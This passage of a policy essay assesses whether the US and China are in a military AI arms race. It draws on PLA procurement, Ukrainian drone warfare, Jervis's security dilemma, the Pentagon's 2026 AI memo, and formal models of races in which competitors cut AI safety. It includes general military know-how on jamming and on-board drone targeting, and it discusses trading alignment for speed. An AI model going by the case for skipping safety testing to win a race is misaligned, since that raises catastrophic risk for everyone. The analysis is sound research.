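Many of the requests concern things the United States is good at. The PLA wants software to recognise submarines from sonar recordings, and forecasts of underwater temperature layers, which affect how well sonar works. It also wants algorithms to determine satellites' orbits and tools to interfere with their signals. One request is for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most of the projects are small, and many allow only three to six months, which suggests that the PLA is trying out many ideas and hoping to hear from firms outside the traditional arms industry.

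Probasco and colleagues conclude that the PLA is emphasising AI that would counter American advantages. This is reasonable, but it rests on their judgement from reading the documents. They did not count requests by purpose, because many were vague or covered several tasks. Other researchers can't easily check that judgement, since the documents are no longer online and Probasco and colleagues withheld citations to them.

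Many of the requests have nothing to do with the United States. The PLA wants face recognition for the gates of its bases, software to detect whether phone owners have been gambling, and portable deepfake equipment for Tibet. It also wants decision-support systems partly because it doesn't trust the judgement of its own officers.

The requests are better evidence that China is reacting to American forces than that it is reacting to American AI. China would want to find American submarines even if the US Navy used no AI. In Richardson's equations, a state responds to all of its rival's arms, so the requests still count as a reaction. But they don't show that one side's AI programme is speeding up the other's, which is what most people mean by an AI arms race.

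The requests also end in December 2024, sixteen months before the Pentagon sent Congress the details of its 2027 budget, so they can't show a response to it. They exclude secret programmes. The paper found no major weapons among them, left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to later papers, and could not determine which projects produced anything that worked.

The United States is also reacting to China to some extent. Deterring China is one of the four main aims of the American defence strategy behind the 2027 budget. Probasco and colleagues recommend that Washington respond to the PLA's plans by investing in deception and in protection against Chinese sensors, and they treat China's quick purchasing as a reason to speed up America's. If officials follow this advice, each country will be reacting to the other in at least these areas.

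### Drones and jammers in Ukraine

The reaction is much easier to see between Russia and Ukraine. Early in the war, small attack drones depended on two radio signals, one carrying the pilot's commands to the drone and the other carrying video back. Both armies therefore bought jammers, which drown out these signals with noise.

Jamming works best near the target. If the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone and a jammer of equal power is 500 metres from it, the jammer's signal reaches the drone 400 times as strong as the pilot's in open air, because radio signals weaken with the square of distance. The pilot therefore loses control in the last few seconds of the flight, when control matters most.

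To get around jamming, drone makers tried other frequencies, and some connected the drone to its pilot with a long fibre-optic cable. They also developed on-board target recognition. The pilot chooses a target while the link still works, and a small computer on the drone then finds the same object in each new video frame and steers towards it. From then on the drone doesn't need the link, so jamming it doesn't help. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) reports that Russia's Lancet attack drone carries an Nvidia computing module for this last stage of flight. It also describes Avengers, a Ukrainian system that scans drone video and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week.

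A defender who can't cut the link has to hit the drone or fool its camera. Nets and guns help at short range. Interceptor drones, which chase other drones and ram them or explode nearby, can protect a larger area and cost far less than air-defence missiles. They also benefit from on-board recognition, because they have to hit a small moving object. The attacker can respond by using faster drones, adding decoys or sending more drones at once, and the defender then needs a better interceptor.

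These steps overlapped, and older drones without AI stayed in use throughout. Still, each side clearly changed its weapons because of what the other did. Kempkey and colleagues say the war has cut development cycles from years to months, although neither side has yet fielded fully autonomous swarms.

### Is a race inside a war the same thing?

Russia and Ukraine fit the working definition, since both are building up drone forces unusually fast and largely in response to each other. Russia's military spending rose by only 5.9% in 2025, its slowest growth since the full-scale invasion, so that year would not count as an arms race under a strict reading of Wallace's spending test. But SIPRI also notes that Russia has shifted towards buying large numbers of cheaper weapons and rapidly expanded its use of drones, partly to make up for losses of aircraft and armoured vehicles.

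A wartime race nevertheless differs from a peacetime one in ways that matter for policy. Armies at war use up what they build, so their arsenals may grow little even when production is high. An army that makes 100,000 drones a month and loses 95,000 adds only 5,000 to its stock. Armies at war also find out within days whether a weapon works, whereas peacetime rivals may spend ten years preparing for weapons they imagine the other has, without learning whether they were right.

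The usual worry about arms races, that they might lead to war, also no longer applies once war has started, leaving only the worry that the fighting will get worse or spread. For these reasons, the war in Ukraine is good evidence of how fast AI weapons can develop under pressure, but poor evidence that the United States and China are already developing theirs in the same way.

### Do smaller wars speed up the great powers?

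Kempkey and colleagues argue that there is still a connection. In their account, fighting improves AI weapons faster than any test range could, and the weapons and lessons then spread. Great powers see what works and buy more of it, and each one's purchases alarm the others. The argument covers wars between a great power and a smaller state, so it applies to the 2026 American campaign against Iran.

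The evidence for the early steps is strong. Kempkey and colleagues describe China, Russia, Iran and North Korea trading battlefield lessons and parts. China supplies an estimated 80% of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian drone factory. But much of what has spread is drones and the skill to use them, not AI. In the case of Mexican drug cartels, whose drone attacks rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, Kempkey and colleagues say that only human skill has been transferred so far.

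American budget documents suggest that recent wars are shaping US military spending. The Pentagon says that Drone Dominance builds on "lessons learned from recent conflicts". The Department of the Air Force (2026) told Congress that its request addresses shortfalls revealed by the Iran campaign. The headline of the Associated Press' *US military pushes for boost in 2027 spending on drones* (2026) makes the same connection. The only hint on the Chinese side is that the PLA has asked for software to translate Ukrainian documents quickly.

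The last step is weak because if the United States and China both study Ukraine and conclude that they need more drones, their spending will rise together without either reacting to the other. Kempkey and colleagues accept that this rise may be parallel modernisation, and that much of the investment may have little to do with any particular war. They also accept that cheap drones in Ukraine have caused very heavy losses in armoured attacks. If drones mainly help defenders, buying more of them might make war between great powers less likely.

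Smaller wars can also take money away from new technology. Rogers said that any surviving reconciliation bill would have to be "skinnied down" to cover the shortfall that operations in Venezuela and Iran had left in the defence budget. The money would go towards replacing missiles the United States has fired, perhaps instead of buying new drones and data centres. Smaller wars seem likely to speed up the development of AI weapons, but it is quite uncertain whether they speed up a race between the United States and China.

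### Domestic causes

Some of the growth has domestic causes. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) quotes President Trump's announcement of 7 January 2026 that the military budget should be $1.5 trillion instead of $1 trillion. The Pentagon gave Congress the programme-by-programme details in April. Announcing a round total three months before the details doesn't look much like a careful response to Chinese AI.

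The largest part of the reconciliation request is $113 billion for the American defence industry, more than the request for AI and autonomy. Officials present it as part of a revival of American manufacturing. It is also partly about foreign rivals, since $48.7 billion is for critical minerals and one aim is to depend less on foreign suppliers. Congress also has its own preferences. The Congressional Research Service reports that House appropriators would pay for the E-7A, a radar plane the Pentagon didn't ask for.

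On the other hand, the Pentagon seems to want drones even when money is short. Emil Michael, its technology chief, said in June that if budget reconciliation failed, the Pentagon would consider giving up some expensive traditional weapons to buy cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg 2026, *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). An official who was only taking advantage of a generous budget would have no reason to offer that trade. The offer shows that he thinks drones are useful in war, but it doesn't show which war he has in mind.

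China's total military spending also looks more like steady modernisation than an all-out race. SIPRI estimates that China spent 1.7% of its economic output on its military in 2025, the same as its average from 2016 to 2024, so military spending rose because the economy grew. A government in an all-out race would probably have raised that share. China could still be moving money towards AI within its military budget, but nobody outside the Chinese government can say how much.

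### Verdicts by case

The United States and China may be in a military AI arms race, but the evidence doesn't establish it. American growth is probably abnormal, but Chinese growth is unknown, and both countries have strong reasons to buy AI regardless of the other's AI. The case would be considerably stronger if Congress funded most of the 2027 request and if China made purchases after April 2026 that clearly responded to the request.

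The table includes the United States and Iran because the Iran campaign affected American drone plans. SIPRI estimates that Iran's military spending fell 5.6% to $7.4 billion in 2025. At that level, Iran can't match an American build-up, even if it learns from the fighting.

| Case | Military purpose | Abnormal growth | Reaction to the rival | Rough parity | Arms race? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
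| United States and China, all forces | Yes | Not in 2025; American budget up sharply in 2026 | Partly | Close enough | Not yet by Wallace's measure |
| United States and China, military AI | Yes | Probably in the United States; unknown in China | Partly, and more to forces than to AI | Yes | Possible, not established |
| Russia and Ukraine, drones and counter-drone weapons | Yes | Yes, though Russia's total budget hides it | Yes, within months | At the front | Yes, inside a war |
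| United States and Iran, drones | Yes | Requested in the United States only | Yes, on the American side | No | No |
| American and Chinese AI companies, civilian sales | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

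## Why governments feel they must move fast

Neither the United States nor China can see much of the other's military AI, and both have reasons to buy more of their own. Governments in that position may hurry even if none wants a war. Political scientists explain this with the security dilemma, in which one state's precautions make another less safe. The best-known account is Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Jervis points out that a person who puts bars on the windows alarms only criminals, but states can seldom protect themselves without threatening others. Before 1914, Britain needed a navy big enough to keep its sea trade open, but a navy of that size could also seize Germany's colonies and cut off its trade, whatever the British intended.

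### Jervis's two questions

Jervis argues that the strength of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether other states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

The advantage is partly a matter of cost. Suppose 50 cents of defence cancels out a dollar of attacking forces. If one state adds $100 million of weapons, its rival can make itself safe again for $50 million. If the first state finds that alarming and responds in the same proportion, it adds $25 million. The responses keep shrinking, and total spending approaches $200 million. If it takes $1.20 to cancel out a dollar, each round of spending is larger than the last, going from $100 million to $120 million, $144 million and so on without end. Timing also matters, because when the side that strikes first usually wins, a crisis can turn into a war that both sides wanted to avoid.

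If attacking forces look different from defensive ones, a peaceful state can buy only defences, and an aggressor's purchases give it away. Jervis combines the two questions into four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Others can't tell attack from defence | Most dangerous: peaceful states arm like aggressors | A milder dilemma, and the usual one in history |
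| Others can tell | No dilemma, but aggression is possible and gives some warning | Safest |

Leaders act on their beliefs about their weapons, which can be wrong. Before 1914 most European leaders thought attack had a big advantage, so they armed heavily and planned to strike early. Once war began, trenches and machine guns gave defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thinks Europe could have been in the safest of his four worlds if its leaders had understood the technology they already had.

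### Where military AI fits

Most military AI belongs in the top row. An image model that finds vehicles is equally useful to an army defending a border and to one crossing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that tools for detecting software flaws may also help attackers find and exploit them. There are exceptions, such as a gun that shoots down missiles close to a ship, but even that can protect an attacking fleet.

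Experts disagree about whether AI favours attack or defence. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019) treated the effect of applications such as drone swarms as one of the most important open questions, and it is still open. Cheap drones have stopped many armoured attacks in Ukraine, which favours defence, but a large enough swarm might overwhelm air defences. In hacking, a defender who runs a flaw-finding tool first can repair the flaws before anyone uses them. But the defender has to repair every machine, because an attacker may need only one with the flaw to get in.

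AI could also weaken a defence that has worked for decades by making missile submarines easier to find. Jervis thought these submarines were stabilising because they could retaliate against cities but were little use for finding and sinking each other. The Chinese military has asked companies for software to recognise submarines by sound.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that a single balance is probably impossible to define, even for hacking alone. People use "balance" to mean the likelihood of attack, the amount of damage or the cost of each side's efforts, and these can move in different directions. Military AI as a whole doesn't fit in a single cell of Jervis's table, but a government that believes attack has the advantage will still act as if it were in the most dangerous world.

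A RAND study, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), offers some reason to doubt that belief. It advises the American military to look for uses of AI that exploit large numbers, deception, cyber resilience and "mission command", which means letting junior commanders decide how to carry out their orders. Deception and resilience help a defender at least as much as an attacker.

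### Why software is harder to count

A missile needs a factory, a launcher and test flights, all of which satellites can watch. SLDinfo's *From Crisis Management to Chaos Management* points out that Cold War arms control depended on each side being able to observe and count what the other had.

An AI model is a file that its owner can copy to a thousand machines in an afternoon, replace overnight, or keep on a server that nobody outside the building knows about. A satellite photograph of drones at an airfield shows how many there are and roughly how far they can fly, but not whether they need pilots. Horowitz (2018) points out in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that the MQ-9 Reaper, a large American drone with a remote pilot, would look the same from outside if it flew itself.

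Foreign analysts can count some of the inputs, such as chips, data centres and power lines. These set a rough limit on how much AI a country can train and run, but the same data centre can serve students and an army on the same day.

This makes it hard to reassure or threaten a rival. In the Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race*, Ved Shinde retells Horowitz's thought experiment about the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. Suppose the American ships blockading Cuba had carried weapons that automatically fired on any Soviet ship that crossed the line. In theory this could have deterred the Soviet captains, because the decision to start a fight would have been theirs alone. But the Americans would have had to convince Moscow that the weapons really were automatic, and Moscow might have thought they were bluffing.

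### The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy

*Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a six-page memo of 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026), is the main American case for speed. In it Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, tells senior staff that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, so "speed wins", and that they should treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

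Hegseth doesn't define "alignment". AI researchers use the word for making a system pursue the goals its developers intend, and most readers have taken him to mean that. In an office memo it could also mean agreement between departments. Either way, he treats delay as more dangerous than imperfect alignment, and he doesn't estimate either risk.

The memo sets up seven projects, each with one leader in charge, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration due within six months:

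| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Combat units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes |
| Ender's Foundry | Faster AI-based simulation |
| Open Arsenal | Technical intelligence becomes weapons "in hours not years" |
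| Project Grant | Deterrence through changing pressure on rivals, with few details |
| GenAI.mil | Commercial models for three million staff |
| Enterprise Agents | AI agents for office work |

Hegseth also wants the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of public release. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. The memo lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers", alongside contracting and hiring, and tells staff to weigh risks as if the country were at war. It also calls for contracts that allow any lawful use of a model, which led to a dispute with Anthropic.

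The memo contains surprisingly little about America's rivals in the race and doesn't name China or any other rival, although a classified annex may. Hegseth writes that commercial innovation in America's private sector is fuelling the race. He also writes that the United States is ahead and has two decades of combat data that no other military can replicate. If so, the country has more time than the rest of the memo implies. Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, objects that Hegseth assumes the race instead of arguing for it. That is a fair description of the public text, though officials may have made the argument elsewhere.

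### Chinese statements

Chinese leaders wrote about getting ahead in AI long before Hegseth did. China's national AI plan of 2017, quoted in Horowitz (2018), called AI a "major strategic opportunity" and proposed to "build China's first mover advantage". Because the plan covered the whole economy, much of the advantage it sought was commercial. But in October 2022 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that China would speed up development of unmanned and intelligent combat capabilities.

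China's official language is more restrained than Hegseth's talk of "dominance". In a position paper for a United Nations weapons conference in 2021, China urged states not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. But soon afterwards the PLA was inviting companies to work on thousands of AI projects, and a country that thinks it is behind has an obvious reason to ask the leader not to press its advantage.

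People in both the United States and China compare the newest models to nuclear weapons. CIA director John Ratcliffe said it would not be wrong to call AI's capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons". Zhou Hongyi, who founded the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 and doesn't speak for his government, used almost the same phrase about Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*.

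### The case for haste

The argument behind these statements runs roughly as follows:

1. A lead in military AI would bring a decisive advantage.
2. A government can't reliably observe how far its rival has got.
3. If it holds back, its rival won't.
4. So delay costs more than error.

The argument for moving fast depends on all three premises. If a lead isn't decisive, it is not worth large risks. If a government could watch its rival, it could wait until it saw a threat. If its rival would slow down too, it would lose little by slowing down.

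### Would a lead be decisive?

A first-mover advantage is the benefit of having a technology before others do. Horowitz (2018) argues that it lasts only as long as the technology is slow to spread. Railways let 19th-century armies move much faster, but companies were building them everywhere to carry goods, so no country could keep the advantage for long. Stealth aircraft, by contrast, had no civilian buyers and were unusually hard to copy.

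Commercial AI models seem closer to railways. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argues that adversaries don't need to break into the Pentagon's systems, because they can question a publicly released model many times and train their own model on its answers, a method called distillation. A lead might last longer in software with no civilian counterpart, such as a program that coordinates a whole battle.

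Horowitz also argues that militaries gain from adopting a technology and organising around it, as well as from having it first. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier but at first used its planes mostly as spotters for battleships. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, realised that the planes could do the attacking. In 1940 Britain, France and Germany all had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, but the Germans had found a much better way to use them together.

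The same could happen with AI. Suppose an American company releases a model six months before a Chinese company matches it. If American forces take nine months to start using a new model and Chinese forces take two, the Chinese will have theirs in service a month earlier. Hegseth's 30-day rule makes sense given this risk. A Pentagon official told the New York Times that the department had recently integrated a version of Gemini within four days of its release. But installing a model is the easy part. Horowitz expects the hardest changes to be those that threaten high-status jobs, and notes that leading powers often fail to see the need for them.

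The Iran campaign shows how much AI can speed up targeting. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Claude, through the Maven Smart System, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That was more than double the pace of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But hitting more targets does not guarantee victory. An article in The Nation (2026) points out that advanced sensors and precision weapons did not bring the United States success in Vietnam, Iraq or Afghanistan. Those wars are an imperfect guide, since the enemies were mostly guerrillas. A naval war with China might depend much more on which side found the other's ships first.

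A lead of a few months probably matters most in hacking, because whoever finds a flaw first can use it before the owner repairs it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), an August reprint of a New York Times article, reports that the Pentagon banned Anthropic's products after the dispute over how it could use them. About two months later, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. "Panic set in," a former official said. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects American military networks, kept using versions of Mythos for both jobs. A senior official who had recently left the government said that shutting this work down would have been "unilateral disarmament".

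The phrase comes from one anonymous person, and it implies that a model is a weapon the other side already has or soon will have. But Pentagon officials said that, in the middle of a war, they had replaced Claude in close to 100% of the military systems that had used it. They evidently thought most of the military could manage without the model, even if the NSA could not.

### What can a rival see?

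Anyone can test a public model, and government institutes in the United States and Britain regularly test Chinese ones. These tests show at least the minimum a rival can do, so the premise that a rival's progress is invisible is wrong about commercial AI. It is much closer to the truth about unreleased models and military systems. Singh argues that nobody outside the AI companies can measure who is winning, so the figures come from people who profit from them. This goes too far for public models, but it is a good reason to be careful with claims about unreleased and military ones.

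American officials' estimates of how the United States compares with China in military AI are hard to reconcile. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in March 2026 some officials privately put the United States 6 to 12 months ahead in using AI for defence. Around the same time, according to New York Times reporting cited in the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*, autonomous drones in a Chinese military parade "set off alarm bells" in the Pentagon, which concluded that it was behind. Both assessments could be true, since drones and language models are different technologies, though the parade showed only what China wanted visitors to see.

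Poor information can also make a rival look stronger than it is. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach the United States and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The next year American intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 such missiles by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential election, and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

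American spy satellites began sending back film in August 1960. By September 1961, analysts had cut their estimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers to between 10 and 25, and the true number was about four. The United States was well ahead, but it still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Many historians think Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for the American lead.

Intelligence can also underestimate a rival. Shortly before the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949, American analysts thought the most likely date was 1953. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't show that a government should hurry. Satellite photographs eventually settled the question of the missile gap, but they can't show what an AI model is able to do.

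### Would the other side hold back?

Jervis uses two games to show when restraint fails. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each side does better by arming, whatever the other does, so if they play only once, both will arm. In the Stag Hunt, hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to chase a rabbit. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag and leaves only for fear that someone else will. If military AI is a Stag Hunt, both governments may arm only because each believes the other won't return its restraint. Even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, restraint can be worthwhile if the game is repeated indefinitely.

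Planners can also overlook restraint. Jervis cites a British army memo of 1903 about a possible railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. He never considered the case in which neither did, and Hegseth's memo has no such case either.

There are a few signs that China might reciprocate. The New York Times reported in August that some Chinese officials had been privately discussing forms of arms control for AI. Evan Medeiros, a former White House official, said that China seemed more interested in talking about AI than about nuclear weapons because it recognised a gap that might favour the United States. In November the US treasury secretary said that Trump and Xi had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans (Lawder and Chiacu,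 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The two countries also share some fears. James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman, argued that the Chinese Communist Party doesn't want rogue AI agents hacking its water authorities any more than Americans do (quoted in DiMolfetta and Robles, 2026, *'Permanent, serious' dialogue needed with China on AI*).

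None of this has required either government to give up much, and neither could easily check whether the other was keeping a promise to hold back. No one has shown whether China would do so.

### Is delay worse than error?

American officials had a similar argument about the hydrogen bomb around 1950. Supporters of a crash programme thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviet Union got the bomb first. Opponents thought the United States had a large enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design in 1955. The three-year lead didn't give the United States a decisive advantage, which somewhat supports the opponents' view, though nobody knows what a Soviet government would have done with the same lead.

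The disagreement depends on how much waiting raises the chance of a disaster. As a rough illustration, suppose that waiting to test a system properly adds a 1% chance of a disaster that does 1,000 units of harm, while skipping the tests adds a 20% chance of an accident that does 20. Waiting then does 10 units of harm on average and rushing does 4, so the government should rush. If the chance of disaster is 0.2%, waiting does only 2 units of harm on average, and the government should wait. Nobody can measure this small probability, and rushing may itself raise it by making the rival hurry.

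Officials changed their minds about this trade-off within months. In May 2026, Trump dropped a draft order for government safety reviews of new models, after advisers argued that its 90-day requirement would help Chinese competitors. If the American lead was six months, as many officials believed, delaying every model by 90 days would have cut it to about three. Then Mythos alarmed the administration, and by August officials had told the leading companies that the government would review new models.

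Governments may also misjudge what they gain by hurrying. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes "hype periods" early in a technology's life, when people think it works better than it does. They trust the machine and stop looking for its mistakes, so an army that hurries during such a period gets less than it expected and is less likely to notice. Later, people can come to trust the technology too little.

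Horowitz thinks the most important factor for nuclear-armed states is confidence in their second-strike forces, the weapons that would survive a surprise attack and let them retaliate. The more confident they are, the less reason they have to use AI dangerously in their nuclear forces. As long as American missile submarines remain hidden, falling a few months behind in AI would not leave the United States defenceless. China has far fewer nuclear weapons and may feel less secure. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, so a large American lead could push a rival into taking the risks Americans most want it to avoid.

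## Whether racing lowers safety

Many people worry that competitors in an AI race will skimp on safety in order to win. For competition to have this effect, cutting safety has to save time, the time saved has to change who wins, and losing has to be bad enough to justify the extra risk. Economists and AI researchers have built mathematical models to work out when these conditions hold. Most of the models describe companies or states developing extremely powerful AI, and few describe weapons.

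### A simple race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) proposed a model that later work still builds on. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so more safety makes a team slower. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e, or "enmity", ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where losing is as bad as a disaster.

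Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team has two options:

- It can stay behind and expect (1 − e)s.
- It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, and expect almost s − Δ.

The rival stays behind as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader's expected payoff is s, so it chooses the highest level of safety that gives its rival no reason to overtake. That level is Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1, which matches the formula in the paper.

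With a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8 if e is 0.25, but only 0.2 if e is 1. The chance of disaster rises from 20% to 80%, even though both teams' capabilities are unchanged. If the leader chose 0.9 in the friendlier case, where e is 0.25, its rival could win by choosing a safety level just under 0.7. The rival's expected payoff would then also be just under 0.7, compared with 0.675 if it lost.

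In this model, racing is most dangerous when the rivals are close in capability and strongly averse to losing. American and Chinese AI systems are only months apart, but nobody knows how to convert that gap into the model's units, so it may not count as close.

Losing is less bad if the winner shares the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by every company to donate part of its winnings to good causes. If the winner gives away half, and all the companies value the causes as much as their own profits, e is effectively halved, which raises safety from 0.2 to 0.4 in the example with e = 1. It is hard to see how two armies could share the advantage of winning a war in the same way.

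### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also ask what happens when teams know less. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. If µ is large, differences in capability usually outweigh anything a team could gain by cutting safety. The table shows the chance of disaster in five cases, calculated from their formulas.

| Teams | e | µ | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
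|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

Teams are always at least as safe when they know no one's capabilities, including their own, as when they know some. A team that doesn't know where it stands expects a small cut in safety to decide the race only occasionally. Two teams that know they are almost level know a small cut will decide it, so both keep cutting. The third row shows that teams can be safer knowing everyone's capabilities than knowing only their own. When µ is low, all the teams are weak, and a team that knows only that it is weak will cut safety for a chance of winning.

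Adding teams usually raises the risk. The exception is in the last two rows, where the risk falls from 5% to 4% if teams know only their own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the better of two.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states racing to use a powerful and dangerous military technology. In the model, states compete less when they learn they are far apart in the race and harder when they learn they are close. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

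### When a disaster would hit everyone

It seems natural that a big enough danger would make rivals cautious. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it won't if everyone faces the same danger. In Tan's model, two states are deciding whether to deploy AGI, which costs I. With probability π the AI is safe and worth V, of which the state that deploys second gets a share S. Otherwise both states suffer a loss D. Their expected payoffs are:

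First to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The term (1 − π)D appears in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Going first is better whenever V is greater than I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is.

Suppose S = 0, π = 0.5, I = 10 and D = 100. A state prefers to go first if V is above 20, but it expects to gain from deploying only if V is above 120. Between 20 and 120, which Tan calls the "suicide region", the state deploys even though it expects a loss. If D rises to 1,000, the region extends from 20 to 1,020.

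The result depends on which options the state compares. It chooses between deploying first and seeing its rival deploy, without considering the possibility that neither will, much like the British memo of 1903 about the Persian railway. Tan justifies this on the grounds that the race is already under way and the rival will go ahead anyway. A state that believed its rival might wait would have to count D.

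The incentive to go first also depends on the winner taking nearly all the value. If the second state kept 40% of it, V would have to reach 100, not 20, before a state wanted to go first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly finds that two states can sustain a pause more easily when the winner's advantage is smaller, or when there is some doubt about whether superintelligence is possible.

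### Low, high and hidden risk

Rivals in a real race can watch each other and change their minds. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let two companies choose their speed at every moment, while safety research advances at a steady, slower rate. Whenever the leading company's AI gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits. What they do depends on the size of that risk:

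- If it is low, both race. Each expects more profit from this than from both holding back, though people outside the companies might disagree.
- If it is intermediate, both racing and keeping pace with safety research are stable. Each company does what it expects the other to do, as in the Stag Hunt.
- If it is high, endless racing is no longer stable. A company on the edge of danger gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't.

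Danger restrains these companies, unlike the states in Tan's model, because a leader that slows down makes itself safer. In that model, a state achieves nothing by holding back, because its rival deploys at once and the danger is just as great.

An older model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) also has a middle range of risk in which individual and collective interests conflict. When the prize is near and cutting safety makes development 1.5 times as fast, they conflict only if a reckless developer's risk of losing everything is between 33% and 78%. Below that range, developers as a group do better by taking the risk, and above it they choose safety without outside pressure.

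Secrecy matters most when the risk is intermediate. If a company can hide new capabilities until it releases them, it can build a lead before its rival responds. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint then survives only if the delay before release is short enough. A companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), studies companies that can stop for good but notice only later that a rival has stopped. If they notice too slowly, both may keep racing until disaster strikes, and they always do if each has too little trust that the other is rational.

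Armstrong and colleagues found that information raises the risk, but their model concerns a different kind of information. Their teams learn who is ahead and then make a single choice, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's companies learn whether a rival is still holding back and can respond if it isn't. Publishing detailed capability scores might therefore make a race more dangerous, while checking whether everyone has slowed down makes it safer. Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to the United States and China, though those countries' military programmes are much harder to watch than a company's product releases.

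### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models how racing affects the risk of catastrophe. Three companies pass through a dangerous period that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. When they race, each uses 50%, the period lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, each would use 0.06%, the period would last 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

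Most of the figures for racing are inputs, while those for the common rule are results. Several inputs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are the group's judgements rather than measurements.

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the period at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project |
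| Chance of catastrophe if government caps the risk | 40% | AI Futures Project |
| Number of companies | 3 | AI Futures Project |
| Computing power that racing companies spend on capability | 50% | Assumed |
| Growth of computing power | Doubles every six months | Assumed |
| Prize as a share of the industry's final value | 50% | Assumed |
| Effect of a one-year head start | Multiplies the odds of beating a rival by 2.5 | Fitted so that racing companies choose 50% |
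| Effect of a year of safety research | Cuts later danger by about 64% | Fitted to the 40% figure |

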